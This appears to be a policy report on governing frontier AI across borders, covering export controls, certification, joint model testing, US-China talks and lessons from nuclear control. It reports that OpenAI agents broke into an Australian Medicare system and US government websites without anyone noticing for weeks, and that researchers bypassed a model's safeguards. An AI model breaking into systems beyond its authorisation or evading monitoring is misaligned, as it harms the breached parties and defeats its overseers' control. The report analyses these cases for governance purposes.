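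A report by Amazon researchers triggered the US government's order to suspend access. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had released the models on 9 June, and the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the security concern.

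The order cut off Americans as well because a company can usually tell which country a user is in but not the user's nationality, an example of Bradford's non-divisibility condition. The government relaxed the order in stages and lifted it on 30 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

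The directive shows that the developer's home state can act quickly but may achieve little by doing so. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests were sound, an attacker could have switched to a model that no American order could withdraw. The November chip rule then deleted a standing control on exporting the trained parameters of some models. The previous administration had written that control, but nobody had ever enforced it. A foreign hospital or bank that relies on an American model therefore has no published criteria for judging when Washington might withdraw the model again.

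### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a way to combine market access with control of inputs. They would have an international body certify each country's system of oversight, and leave it to national trade laws to punish those that fall short. The proposal works in steps:

1. States agree on minimum standards for civilian AI and set up an International AI Organization.
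2. Each government writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own companies.
3. The organisation audits the government's regime, without licensing companies itself, and grants or refuses a certificate.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country.
5. They also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to that country.
6. Applying both bans can itself be a condition of certification, so a member that keeps trading with outsiders risks becoming one.

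Without the last step, each certified state would gain by continuing to buy cheap products from the banned country while the other states enforced the ban.

Trager and colleagues borrow from aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets aviation standards, and individual states can act when those standards aren't met. In January 2014 the American aviation regulator decided that its Indian counterpart fell short, which stopped Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015. India wanted access to a large market and could fix the fault at a modest cost.

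The November chip rule applies the same idea one-sidedly. When BIS considers a licence for one of the five countries, it weighs the effectiveness of that country's export controls and its cooperation with American enforcement. It may also impose import restrictions on a country whose government tolerates evasion. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that Malaysia's second finance minister responded, "We will comply", and said the country was tightening its controls. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the curbs would, at worst, reduce growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027. This is some evidence that grading countries can influence governments, though here the grade concerns smuggling to China and a single state awards it.

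The more a country needed the members' markets and chips, the more certification would bind it. It could work well on a small state that hoped to attract laboratories with light regulation. If the United States refused to join, however, the members would have to ban American AI and everything made with it, which few governments would do. Customs officers would also struggle to apply the import ban, because a drug designed with an uncertified model looks like any other drug and a downloaded open-weight model never passes through a port. The proposal leaves out military AI, which governments would be least willing to let others audit.

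### Testing models together

National AI institutes cannot compel a foreign company, but they can share what they learn about its models. A network of AI safety institutes was founded in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. A year later it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member, and the channel for AI incidents that it and the United States agreed to in September 2026 is separate from the network.

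The AI safety institutes' starting budgets were small compared with the cost of a frontier model. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute. Canada promised C$50 million over five years and Australia A$29.9 million, while Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in 2024. The British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024. The wider network of institutes has run trial tests on the same model in several countries, partly to see how much different methods change the results.

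A joint test begins when a developer agrees to it, and the result is not binding. Anthropic says that the American government and the British institute both tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that the work took thousands of hours across all the testers. The American government still ordered the suspension three days after release, because of a finding by another company. Anthropic then promised the American government wider access before release, faster warnings and staff to work beside its evaluators. It made no such promises to other governments in that announcement, so what they learn may depend on what the American government shares.

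Sharing test results may be the cheapest useful thing that separate regimes can do. Kenya cannot afford to test every frontier model, but it can read a British report and warn its banks. National testing institutes would be far more useful if their governments agreed to consider restricting a model whenever any one institute reported a serious finding about it.

### What a frontier developer must do in 2026

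A developer that sells worldwide faces several sets of rules, which overlap in some places and leave others empty.

| Rules | Before release | After an incident | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | No general duty to test; a voluntary accord recommends internal controls and an outside auditor | The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board | No public authority receives the reports or can punish a breach of the accord |
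| California | Large developers publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use | They report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone |
| China | Some public services need a security assessment and registration | Providers must remove illegal content and report it | The rules for generative AI omit research and services not offered to the public in mainland China |
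| European Union | Providers of the largest models assess and reduce risks and document tests | They report serious incidents to the AI Office | The Act may not cover a model still in testing |

President Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the federal accord at the White House on 29 September. It calls for controls during training and a team to prevent unintended intrusions. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that the companies will in effect police themselves. He adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are planning their own standards body for early 2027, which would help define how companies report incidents. Export controls are binding federal law, but they govern who may have a chip or a model and include few rules on how a company should test it.

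US states have partly filled the gap in federal law. California's law took effect in January 2026 and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Most of the leading American laboratories have their headquarters in California, so the state's law covers them without claiming authority abroad. It could therefore have more practical effect on the rest of the world than many national laws, though Congress could still override it.

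China's rules reach foreign services in one way. If a generative AI service offered from abroad breaks them, the authorities can have it blocked. That protects users inside China from unapproved products, but it does little to protect people harmed by a Chinese model that someone downloads in Mexico.

### The Medicare breach under each country's law

OpenAI notified Australia of the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened and at least 29 days after the company's security team had documented it. Görgen notes that OpenAI then left the breach off a list of incidents published with its own reporting protocol. Closer supervision at home had not prevented similar lapses. OpenAI agents had also got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission that summer, and the company learned of it from researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory.

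Australia's Criminal Code covers unauthorised access to restricted data even when the person acts from abroad, provided the result occurs in Australia. The main legal obstacle was that the offence requires someone who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. To convict a company, prosecutors would have to show that it authorised or permitted the act. They would probably fail if nobody at OpenAI told the agent to break in or knew that it was doing so. Australian law places the duty to notify people of a data breach mainly on the organisation that held the data, which in this case had not noticed the intrusion.

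American law has a similar problem. The federal anti-hacking statute can cover computers in other countries, but it too requires intentional access. California's reporting duty probably did not apply either, since nobody was hurt. That duty also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but breaking into someone else's website does not fit that description.

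The breach had no victim in the EU. The Commission could still treat it as evidence that OpenAI, which sells in Europe, assesses its risks badly, and might fine the company for that, but Australia would get no compensation. China's rules for public AI services did not cover an American company's internal research. Certification would have helped only if Australia had been willing to bar American AI until American oversight improved. The network of institutes had no right to inspect an agent that OpenAI was running privately.

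Australia's best remedy is the national law it has since promised, which would make incident reports compulsory. OpenAI has customers in Australia, so the government can make prompt reporting a condition of serving them. The Australian market is far smaller than the European one, but sending a notice is so easy that developers would be unlikely to leave over it. This requirement could have removed most of the 29-day delay without any international body.

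A reporting requirement would not have shortened the weeks-long delay before OpenAI recorded the breach, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Shortening that delay requires monitoring AI agents while they run inside the laboratory, which costs more and exposes commercial secrets. Australia could demand this too, but it would have to trust the company's claim that the monitoring took place, whereas the United States could send someone to check.

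## How rival states can keep an agreement with no authority above them

No court can make the United States or China keep a promise about AI. An agreement between them would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps it because breaking it would leave that side worse off. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, gives an exact condition under which this works, and Cold War history broadly fits it. AI makes the condition harder to meet because a state that cheats might gain a great deal and its rival might be slow to notice.

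### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two states agree to put every frontier model through safety tests that take months. Every year, each state either complies or secretly skips the tests. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 3. If both cheat, each gets 1, because they race each other and run more risk. If only one cheats, it pulls ahead and gets 5, while the other gets 0.

If the states face this choice only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. A state that cheats gets 5 instead of 3 if the other complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Both therefore cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had complied.

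Repetition changes the calculation, because a state that cheats this year can lose the other's cooperation in later years. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one. It is low if a government is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon. Suppose both states follow a trigger strategy, complying until the other cheats and then cheating for ever.

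Call the payoff from cheating alone T, the payoff when both comply R, and the payoff when both cheat P. A state that always complies gets R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets T once and P in every later period, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, δ must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. If cheating alone brings 50 instead of 5, δ must be at least 47/49, or about 0.96. Slow detection also raises the requirement. If a cheating state collects T for four periods before the other state notices, δ⁴ replaces δ in the condition, and δ must be at least about 0.84 in the first case.

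| Gain from cheating alone (T) | Periods of cheating before punishment | Lowest δ that sustains compliance | Highest chance per period that the relationship ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.84 | 16% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.96 | 4% |
| 50 | 4 | 0.99 | 1% |

The last column applies if a government cares equally about every period and discounts the future only because the relationship might end for some unrelated reason, such as a war over Taiwan. In the bottom row, a 2% annual chance of the relationship ending this way would be enough to make cheating worthwhile.

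These figures understate the problem of a decisive lead, because the formula assumes that the deceived state can always punish the cheat afterwards. Suppose instead that cheating might put a state so far ahead that it collects T for ever. Even a perfectly patient state would then cheat if the chance of getting that far ahead exceeded (R − P)/(T − P), which is 50% when T is 5 and about 4% when T is 50.

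An agreement also weakens when both states can foresee the last round. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both states cheat then. That removes the reason to comply in the round before, and so on back to the start. A government might reason this way if it expects superintelligent AI to settle its contest with a rival on a known date. The race model discussed earlier has a single winner and no second round, so the threat of later punishment cannot restrain either state.

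Permanent punishment also works badly if monitoring produces false alarms. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, an agreement would last 20 years on average before one ended it. States could instead return to compliance after two periods of punishment, which would deter cheating in the first case if δ were at least about 0.62. But when T is 50, each period of punishment lowers the cheat's payoff by only 2, against an initial gain of 47, so the punishment would have to last at least 24 periods.

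Meeting the condition makes compliance possible but does not guarantee it. Two states that each expect the other to cheat will both cheat, however patient they are. Non-binding talks can therefore be useful if they change what each side expects.

### Agreements between Cold War rivals

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals' conduct easier to interpret and lower the risk of accidental war. The best known is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were not joining the war. According to War on the Rocks (2026), the hotline led to a 1987 agreement on permanent risk-reduction centres, whose role the two governments extended to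 cyber crises in 2013. Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with American and Soviet warships and aircraft that harassed one another. It banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships, and officers from the two navies met every year to go through complaints. The agreement easily met the repeated-game condition, because a captain who broke the rules gained very little and the other ship's crew saw the violation at once. It also survived violations, including one in 1988 when Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

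Limits on weapons were a harder test, since a hidden stock of missiles could have mattered in a war. In 1972 the superpowers froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and restricted missile defences. Each side checked the other with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's, and a joint commission handled disputes. Later treaties added inspectors on the ground. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and took the radar down. The treaty survived partly because one radar could not win a war and because the United States saw it before it was finished.

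The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, had no provision for monitoring. The Soviet Union secretly built up a programme that employed tens of thousands of people, and Russia acknowledged it only in 1992. A weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory from outside. If a state that cheats can expect to go undetected for 20 years, even the modest temptation in the first row of the table requires a δ of about 0.97.

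AI falls somewhere between these cases. Satellites can detect a large data centre, just as they could detect a missile silo, but they cannot show whether its owner is training a dangerous model or running a shopping site. War on the Rocks adds that governments are unsure what military advantages AI will bring, which makes them reluctant to accept any limit.

Even well-monitored agreements lasted only while both sides wanted them. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

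### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The 2026 talks between the United States and China on AI began as a side topic in trade talks. In September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described the exchange as the countries' first AI dialogue, but their officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.

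After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two announcements. The White House promised the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese government promised it "in November". The White House also used "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for the whole technology, where the Chinese government used "artificial intelligence". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

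In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said the channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents. He also warned that they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention testing before release, so that part of the agenda was an American expectation, not yet a joint commitment.

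Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip export rules. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). While in Shenzhen, Trump rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI. On 20 November he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody explained what these would be or when negotiations would start.

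The same day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him in full. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version would let machines take minor actions on their own. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

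VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from Shenzhen contains the military understanding. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry referred to human control in general and mentioned no limits on military systems. The evidence for a specific military promise is therefore one American official's television interview, though Xi's public words are consistent with it.

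Military contacts between the two countries have gone further than their contacts on AI. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to talk about unsafe encounters at sea. But a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing had revealed after the September visit, was still unfinished in November. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to differing views within the American administration. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

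### Gaps in the channel

A hotline for AI incidents needs a shared definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash. Public statements also did not specify how serious an incident must be before a government reports it, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

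Staffing matters because a channel is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A technical office with orders to answer at any hour might work better in a crisis than a line between ministers, who may refuse a call in protest.

Suppose an AI agent being tested by an American laboratory broke into the control system of a Chinese power grid, as other agents have broken into government websites. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, points out that it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A real attacker would also claim that it was an accident. Beijing would have more reason to believe that explanation if Washington handed over the agent's activity logs and the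 intrusion then stopped.

Washington would also have to know about the break-in, and it might not if the laboratory noticed as late as OpenAI did in Australia. If no message came over the line, that could mean that nothing had happened, that nobody had noticed or that somebody was hiding it. The September agreement includes no way to verify which was true.

Rival governments would have little temptation to misuse a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which is a good reason to expect it to last. Neither wants the other to mistake an accident for an attack, and a government that lied would not be believed the next time it needed to be. A government might still conceal an incident to avoid revealing a secret capability. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with technical information that is not sensitive. He thinks an arms control treaty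 for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Checking the military understanding would be much harder. An outside observer watching a missile in flight cannot tell whether a person approved the launch, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even when a person does approve a launch, the approval may mean little. Kitsch Liao, a China analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits set out which decisions belong to humans. If a commander orders a strike because of a false AI-generated report, a human has still been involved in the decision. Each state has its own reasons to keep control of its weapons, so both may keep the promise without monitoring, at least until one thinks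 human approval makes its forces too slow.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Rivals might also restrain each other through threats, without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

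Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state would have two reasons to fear a rival that was about to build superintelligent AI. The rival might keep control of the system and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. In either case the state would want to stop the project, and they argue that large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. A state that seeks dominance should therefore expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, which removes much of the reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this position.

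The threats escalate in steps. A state would first spy on the project, then use hackers or insiders to covertly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the building. To keep the standoff stable, the paper recommends that states make these steps clear in advance, build data centres away from cities, and increase transparency so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake.

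In the repeated game, the threat of sabotage lowers T, the payoff from cheating alone. Suppose that payoff would be 50, but a rival's sabotage succeeds nine times in ten and leaves the cheater with nothing for that period. The expected gain falls from 50 to 5, and the δ needed for compliance falls from 0.96 to 0.5. If sabotage succeeds only half the time, the expected gain is 25 and δ must still be about 0.92, so a threat that often fails helps very little.

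States probably could not rely on sabotage, because they would have to see the danger in time. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliating after an obvious attack, whereas MAIM depends on interrupting a project before it succeeds. Rivals might miss a laboratory's decisive advance if it came from better methods that used no more chips or electricity. Defenders of MAIM can reply that a state does not need certainty, since frontier projects have many employees and large buildings for spies to target. That reply is reasonable if the project takes years, but much weaker if the final advance takes weeks.

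It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. AI improves gradually, and a model that automates most research could be an ordinary commercial product or the start of a bid for dominance. Rivals could agree on thresholds, but as with a treaty, they would need to define them and have a way to check whether a state had crossed them. Some vagueness might make both sides more cautious, but it also gives a nervous government more excuses to strike early.

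Sabotage may only cause delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. An AI developer can keep copies of a model in several places and build its next data centre underground. Supporters of sabotage answer that a state could repeat it, and that even a delay of months leaves time to negotiate. But the victim would learn from each attack where its defences were weak.

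The threat also has to be credible without starting the war it is meant to prevent. Bombing a data centre inside a nuclear-armed state would invite retaliation, so its government might not believe the threat. Covert hacking is less dangerous, but it is a weak deterrent because a state that reveals how it would get in allows its rival to fix the vulnerability. The range of steps reduces this problem by giving a government options short of bombing. Deterrence would work less well against a state already far ahead, since that state could use its AI to find and repair its own weaknesses. Its rivals would then have a reason to attack before the lead grew too large.

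MAIM would also leave most states as bystanders. Australia and Barbados could not credibly threaten an American data centre, and China would have no reason to attack one over a stolen Medicare file. China would act only against projects it judged a threat to itself, at a time of its choosing, and other countries would share the consequences if it was wrong.

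## What nuclear control shows about a world authority and about inspection

Arms treaties and threats of sabotage both leave each state with the dangerous technology. In 1946 the United States proposed instead that an international authority control the world's uranium and every plant that could make material for an atomic bomb, and offered to give up its own bombs eventually. The plan failed within a year. In 1957 governments founded a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants but doesn't own them. These two episodes are the closest we have to a historical test of a single authority against supervised national programmes, though there is only one case of each.

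### The argument for ownership

The State Department gave the problem to a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and the committee gave it to five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential member. Historians call their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants started by trying to design an inspection system and unanimously concluded that inspection alone could not work.

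Their main reason was that reactor fuel and bomb material are made by mostly the same steps. A state that had promised not to build bombs could lawfully do much of the work, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. Few good scientists would want such a job. An agency that did no research of its own would also fall behind the people it was policing, and it could not search for a factory that worked on a principle it had never heard of. And each state's suspicion that others were cheating would give it a reason to cheat first.

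The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. National governments could still do research and generate power under licence. Any dangerous plant under national control would be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to judge its owner's intentions. The Authority would do its own research, including on explosives, to stay ahead of anyone who cheated. It would also spread its plants among countries, so that if the system collapsed and each host seized the plants on its soil, no state would gain a decisive lead.

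All this depended on uranium being the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, which meant that controlling uranium was enough to control the bomb. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that the problem would be vastly harder if clay or iron could also sustain one.

The consultants said less about punishment. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the plan, enforcement would rely more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate penalties. The Authority would give early warning, and other states would then have to act.

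### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's proposal, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of what the episode might teach about AI. His version of the plan left mining and refining largely to private industry and centred on punishing violations.

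In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He calculated that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, too little time for a long debate. The five permanent Security Council members would therefore lose their veto over punishment in atomic matters. The United States would wait until the whole system was working before it stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had. Delegates applauded, but many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *international faces to the sun*.

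Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so it alone would have had to disarm.

Neither side changed its position. In December the commission approved the American plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so its abstention effectively blocked it.

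The dispute over the veto may have mattered little. Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out at the time that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the UN would collapse anyway, and the others would be free to respond, including by war. A rule against vetoes would not have given them any more force. Likewise, being able to outvote a great power would not give a world authority over AI any means of compelling that country to comply.

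### Why the plan failed

The order of the steps in Baruch's plan was a real obstacle. The plan began with a survey of uranium supplies, which would have revealed Soviet secrets while the United States kept its bombs and could still back out. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. A fairer order would have been hard to devise, because only the United States had bombs to give up.

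Secrecy was probably a deeper obstacle. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have revealed where the Soviet plants were, at a time when several American generals favoured bombing them before they could produce a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have satisfied the United States without looking like a threat to the Soviet Union's existence.

The American monopoly made compromise look unnecessary. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought Soviet industry was far too backward to copy it, and one war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Better intelligence on the Soviet program might have made Washington more generous, but Zaidi and Dafoe think it could also have set off a preventive war.

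Both governments also negotiated in bad faith. By mid-1946 the Truman administration had little hope of an agreement and kept talking mainly for propaganda. The Soviet Union did the same, but it also wanted information about the American programme. Joseph Stalin was fully committed to building a Soviet bomb and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. His documents in University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable.

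Of these explanations, Stalin's refusal to accept inspectors comes closest to explaining the failure on its own, since no version of the plan could have worked without them. But his refusal was tied to the American monopoly on the bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that removing any one cause would not have prevented it, though they warn that historians know much less about the Soviet side. They think the plan could have succeeded only in very different circumstances, such as equal military power or much less conflict over Europe and Asia.

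Some of the lessons of nuclear control are encouraging for AI. The United States officially offered to give up its atomic monopoly, on terms that would have seemed naive a few years earlier, because a new weapon and a terrible war had made politicians willing to consider a wider range of options. But support was shallow, because some backers wanted control only on terms that required no sacrifice from their own country, and scientists who might have improved the plan spent much of 1946 fighting over domestic atomic law.

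The other lesson is that a proposal's timing affects whether rivals see it as fair. A 2025 review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites Boudreaux's conclusion that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's advantage. China would raise that objection to an American proposal for world control of AI as long as the United States was restricting Chinese access to chips.

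### Einstein and Russell on world government

Baruch's Authority would have governed only one technology, which Albert Einstein thought was not enough. In an *Atlantic Monthly* article of November 1945, he argued that as long as sovereign states kept their own armies, they would prepare for war and eventually fight, and that a ban on one weapon would not hold once they did. The bomb had only made this old problem more urgent. He wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to found a world government and give it all their military forces and the secret of the bomb. He admitted he feared that such a government might become a tyranny, though less than he feared another war.

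By 1947 Einstein had concluded that if the Soviet Union refused to join a world government, other countries should form one without it, provided they let it join later and included at least two-thirds of the world's main industrial areas. Four leading Soviet scientists replied publicly that a world government would serve American capital. Einstein supported a supranational authority for the rest of his life. In April 1955, days before he died, he signed a manifesto with the philosopher Bertrand Russell that asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully. It warned that abolishing war would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty" but did not propose a constitution for a world state.

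Russell also believed that only a single authority with a monopoly on major weapons could prevent an atomic war, but he expected Stalin to join only under pressure. Between 1945 and 1948 he urged the United States to use its temporary advantage to threaten war if the Soviet Union refused international control. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, a listener at one speech remembered him calling for the United States to attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb. His defenders reply that he wanted only to threaten war and expected the threat to succeed.

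Russell later denied having favoured such a war, then conceded in a 1959 BBC interview that he had been willing to risk one and said he did not repent of it. By then both sides had hydrogen bombs, and he was campaigning for Britain to give up its own. He still argued for a world government in *Has Man a Future?* (1961), but now by consent. This change follows from his own premises, since threatening war to impose unity makes sense only while the other side cannot retaliate. That period lasted four years, during which the American public was tired of war and most officials did not think the danger urgent.

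### Inspection without ownership

The system governments eventually built looks more like the one Acheson's consultants had rejected. The IAEA began work in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear power and check that states did not turn it to military use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them for the time being but had to pursue disarmament in good faith. In return for this commitment and a right to civilian technology, all other members gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspection.

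Inspection under the treaty, which the IAEA calls safeguards, works roughly as follows:

1. The state declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of its plants.
2. Plant operators keep accounts of everything that enters, leaves or changes form.
3. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements and samples, and use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits.
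4. The agency reports each year whether it found any sign that material had gone missing.
5. If a state does not comply, the agency's board of 35 governments can refer it to the Security Council, where the veto applies.

The accounting uses one equation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 100 kg, ships 80 kg and then counts 517 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. The cause might be theft or measurement error. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an error of 1% could therefore lose track of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. At plants of that size, the agency has to rely heavily on cameras, seals and knowledge of the plant's design.

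In 2025 International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities, or about ten days per facility, and drew conclusions for 179 states, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. The 300 inspectors whom Acheson's consultants wanted for one plant would have worked about 75,000 days a year, over five times the IAEA's current total worldwide. The IAEA needs fewer days partly because instruments now do much of the monitoring, but also because it attempts much less. It does not follow scientists from job to job, and it cannot treat an enrichment plant as a violation, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows states to have one.

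Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that compares this history with AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. In the nuclear case, countries found partial enforcement easier to agree on.

### Four countries under inspection

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. In January 2025 there were nine, with 12,241 warheads between them, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of them. Of the other four, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and left. No state is known to have made a bomb from declared material while inspectors still had access to it.

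Regular inspections in Iraq missed a large secret enrichment programme. Iraq was a member of the treaty, and the agency had found nothing wrong at its main nuclear centre, south of Baghdad. Inspectors discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Part of it was in buildings at the same centre that they had had no right to enter, because their inspections covered what Iraq declared and it had not declared the programme.

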